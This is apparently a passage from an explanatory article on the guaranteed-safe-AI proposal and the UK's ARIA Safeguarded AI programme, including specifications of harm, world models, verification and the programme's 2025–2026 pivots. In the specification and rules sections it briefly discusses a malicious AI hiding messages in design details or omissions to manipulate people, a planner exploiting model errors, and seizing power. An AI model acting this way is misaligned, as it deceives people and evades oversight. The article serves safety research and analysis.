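If the range for drug removal is wrong with probability at most 0.001 per dose, 100 doses are safe with probability at least 90.5%. For 10,000 doses, this lower limit falls below 0.01%, although the actual probability of safety may be higher because a wrong model need not lead to harm. Keeping the lower limit at 99% over 10,000 doses would require a per-dose error probability ε of about one in a million. By the rule of three, establishing that ε would require about 3 million doses without a model error.

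The formula also assumes that the risk at each step is at most ε, whatever happened at earlier steps. Without that assumption, adding up the risks still gives a probability of at least 1 − n·ε that all n steps are safe. For 100 doses this is 90% instead of 90.5%, and the difference is small whenever the total risk is small.

A more serious problem is that ε may depend on the AI. A system that searches thousands of plans for the one with the best predicted result is likely to find plans whose predicted results are better than their actual results. An error rate measured on ordinary plans would then be too low for the plans the system picks. This is another case of distribution shift, caused here by the system's own choice of plans.

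Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and handing control to a simpler backup if any appear. A backup is needed because switching the system off is not always safe. For example, a car on a motorway still needs a driver. A developer can also limit n by approving the system for a short period and verifying it again before the next one.

### Can anyone specify harm?

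"Do no harm" is harder to write down than a limit of 100 mg. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point based on causal models, which represent what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The model gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1 and includes a default value for what one would normally expect. An action causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

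Suppose a dose leads to an outcome valued at 0.5 for a patient, when giving no dose would have led to one valued at 0.7. The dose caused harm if the default is 0.6 but not if it is 0.4, although the patient would have been better off without it in both cases. The definition makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose the default and put a value on every outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that using the definition in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

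Critics consider writing the specification the central problem. A specification might forbid an AI from physically interfering with people, but an AI can also harm them by talking to them. Good advice and manipulation both change what someone believes, and nobody has a formal rule that allows the first and forbids the second. The critics suspect that writing such a rule is about as hard as aligning the AI with human values, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

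Defenders of the proposal reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for, and that AI could help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. They also narrow the goal until someone solves the larger problem, and would keep very capable systems from influencing people except through the agreed results of a task. The AI might design a bridge, for example, but not chat with the public.

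That concession removes much of the difficulty, but it also excludes many of the things people use AI for. Indirect influence also remains possible, because a malicious system could hide a message in the irrelevant details of a design that meets its specification. Defenders would discourage this by penalising needless complexity. Critics answer that a system can also mislead by leaving something out, which adds no complexity. A penalty might work well in practice, but nobody has proved that it rules out manipulation.

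### Rules that leave nothing to do

Designers can avoid defining harm exactly by forbidding anything that might be harmful, but they may then forbid everything useful as well. Suppose the patient's relatives might also give up to 30 mg between doses. If they do so every time, the drug can build up to 100 mg from their doses alone, so any regular dose from the program, however small, would break the guarantee. The program would then have to withhold the drug even though the patient needs it.

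Defenders of the proposal agree that its most likely failure is a system that does nothing. They believe some valuable tasks would still be possible. For example, robots could install solar panels without injuring animals or permanently altering existing structures, while speaking to people only from a fixed script.

Defenders of the proposal would accept some risk, for instance one catastrophe per thousand years. That gives the system more freedom, but critics point out that a future with no catastrophe can still be one that hardly anyone wants. A system might keep the world in such a future because that future is easy to predict. Defenders would penalise unnecessary effects and limit how far ahead the system's goals extend. A time limit gives the system less reason to control the distant future, but the guarantee also ends at that limit.

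The hospital could instead measure the drug in the patient's blood before each dose. The program can then give more when the level is low and nothing when it is high, and the limit holds whatever the relatives do. More information can make a rule less restrictive without weakening the guarantee, but here the guarantee also depends on the blood test being accurate.

### Is the world too complex to model?

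One objection is that chaotic systems, biology and people may be impossible to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI that could carry out a complicated plan to seize power would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

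Including uncertainty helps, but it can make the guarantee too weak to use, for example if it only places the risk between 0.1% and 100%. The argument from dangerous AI seems less convincing, because an AI only needs to predict well enough for one plan to succeed, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge might also be in a neural network that no one can interpret. All methods make assumptions, but different ones, and a test of the real machine needs no description of its hardware.

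Critics use DNA synthesis to illustrate the scale of the problem. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. It is therefore infeasible to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless by simulating years of a body's life. Defenders reply that nobody proposed this, and that the paper mentions synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

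The paper's examples support both sides. One is a machine that refuses every sequence on a list. Guaranteeing this requires proving only a property of the machine's outputs, which today's methods could probably do. Another is an AI that checks whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a limit. This is a property of outcomes, so guaranteeing it requires a model connecting sequences to disease. The first guarantee is far easier to prove, but it offers no protection against a pathogen that isn't on the list.

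### Proofs about machines in the physical world

Critics also argue that no one has produced a proof of this kind for a physical system in use. Engineers verified parts of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

The objection is correct about proofs that make no assumptions about the physical world. Proofs with such assumptions exist, including those for following distances, and defenders compare the proposal to the verification of aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade, an improvement they credit to better theory. That is good evidence that mathematical models are useful, but bridge engineers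 use them to estimate loads and add safety margins, and don't claim to have proved that a bridge will stand.

A proof may also not apply to the machine actually in use. A buyer could check every step of a proof about a DNA synthesiser and still not know whether their own machine has the same circuits, or whether someone has tampered with it. An online AI service is even harder to check, because the user never sees the computer that runs it. Critics conclude that these proofs would require continual inspections, which undermines the hope that rival companies or countries could rely on them without trusting each other much.

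Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building up from simple sensors and chips that can prove their identity and erase their secret keys if anyone opens them. The problem remains open. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme based on these ideas, includes the goal of giving outsiders good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in front of them.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

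The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the programme and gave it £59 million. Dalrymple was its first director. According to Ammann, its aim in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

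The work had three parts. Researchers would create the mathematical languages and software, one organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use them, and other teams would test the results on real problems. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams started on the last part in April 2025.

By late November 2025 ARIA had cancelled the £18 million grant. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities the grant was meant to fund, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. The money went to the software tools instead.

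In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, those projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but rapid progress had ruled that out. Ammann, who took over as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity.

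Ammann's thesis describes tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write software along with proofs that it is correct. People would focus on the specifications and assumptions, where mistakes would matter most. The theory still covers random, nondeterministic and continuous systems, and both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems.

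This is a more achievable goal than the original one. The world model for a firewall mainly has to describe a processor and a network protocol, which people designed and documented, and the specification can define which messages get through. AI progress may also make such proofs easier to produce. But a verified firewall would provide little evidence about whether anyone can guarantee the effects of an advanced AI that gives advice, runs experiments or manages a company. Ammann still lists as an open question how far the programme can depend on AI models remaining steerable up to 2030.

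The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and is now developing applications with companies. Some of the theory projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* have closed, including Kosoy's on learning theory, while others continue, such as one at Oxford on certifying AI agents.

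The cybersecurity work has barely started. ARIA invited proposals until 1 July 2026 from teams that would build and verify critical components and from teams that would try to break them. It has since funded eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. None appears to have published results by early October 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
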